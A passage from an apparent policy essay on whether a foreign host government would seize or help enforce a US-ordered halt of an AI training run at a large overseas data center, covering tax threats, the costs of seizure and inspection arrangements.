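The host's leverage may also work without a seizure. If Washington knew that American companies could lose a large campus because of a halt order, it might delay or narrow the order. How much this threat would matter depends on how much computing is at risk. Based on estimates by Richardson and colleagues, about 29% of the computing Washington could reach was outside the United States in 2024. It was spread over many countries, so losing the computing in any one of them would have been painful but manageable. A 5-gigawatt campus would put much more computing in one place.

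### The threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" because "China will take all of them". He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He also said that his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

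It was unclear whether the tax would cover existing sites or only AI data centers, and many cloud sites do both AI and ordinary computing. Amazon had recently announced plans to invest €18 billion in Germany, partly in data centers, and Google had committed €13 billion to Finland, according to Deutscher. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, although the administration could block some projects by refusing chip licenses. By early December the White House had threatened the tax but had apparently not published a bill or a rule.

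If Trump carried out his threat to ban new American data centers abroad, fewer would be exposed to seizure in the future, but existing ones would be less safe. A host that expects more American investment has something to lose by seizing a site, and a ban would remove much of that reason to hold back. The administration could keep some leverage by allowing expansion in approved countries.

### If one run seems decisive

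A host might ignore all these costs if it believed a single training run could decide its security. Suppose American penalties would cost it $50 billion and it sees an even chance that Washington would impose them. The expected cost is then $25 billion. If a seized run has a 10% chance of producing a model the host can use, the seizure makes sense only if that model is worth more than $250 billion. Few governments would put that value on a commercial model they could rent for far less. But a government that feared losing a war might put almost any value on a model that could prevent defeat.

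The host government might also overestimate the advantage it would gain from the model. American developers would probably have similar models at home, so one stolen training run would be unlikely to give the host an advantage over the United States. An advantage over a regional enemy is more plausible, though the host could often get much of it by buying access to existing models. If the run were decisive, Washington would recognize that too and respond much more harshly than it would to a commercial dispute.

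The danger of seizure is greatest when the host has little left to lose. A Gulf government that depended on American interceptors in a war with Iran would have a strong reason not to anger Washington. If the United States had already withdrawn its protection, the same government might see the AI run as a replacement for that protection. Reprisals can also increase the danger by leaving the host with less to lose. After Eisenhower cut Cuba's sugar quota in 1960, Castro had one less reason to spare the remaining American companies, and he nationalized them within months.

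### If the host shares the fear

Washington's order might instead persuade the host that the run is dangerous. The host would then have little reason to continue the run and could help enforce the halt by guarding the site or keeping the power off. To get that help, Washington would have to share its evidence, perhaps including details of the model's abilities that it would prefer to keep secret.

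The host might still object if the halt applied only to its own territory. If a similar run continued in Texas, Emirati officials could conclude that Washington was less worried about the technology than about who controlled it. Washington could address that suspicion by stopping comparable runs at home and letting the host verify that they had stopped. It could also offer the host's hospitals and ministries computing from another site, so that the host would lose less by obeying the order.

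A host government that believed the danger was real but distrusted the operator might want its own people in the building to make sure nobody restarted the training run or removed a checkpoint. It could ask for resident inspectors, who would need access to the machines' power readings and job records but no control over the company.
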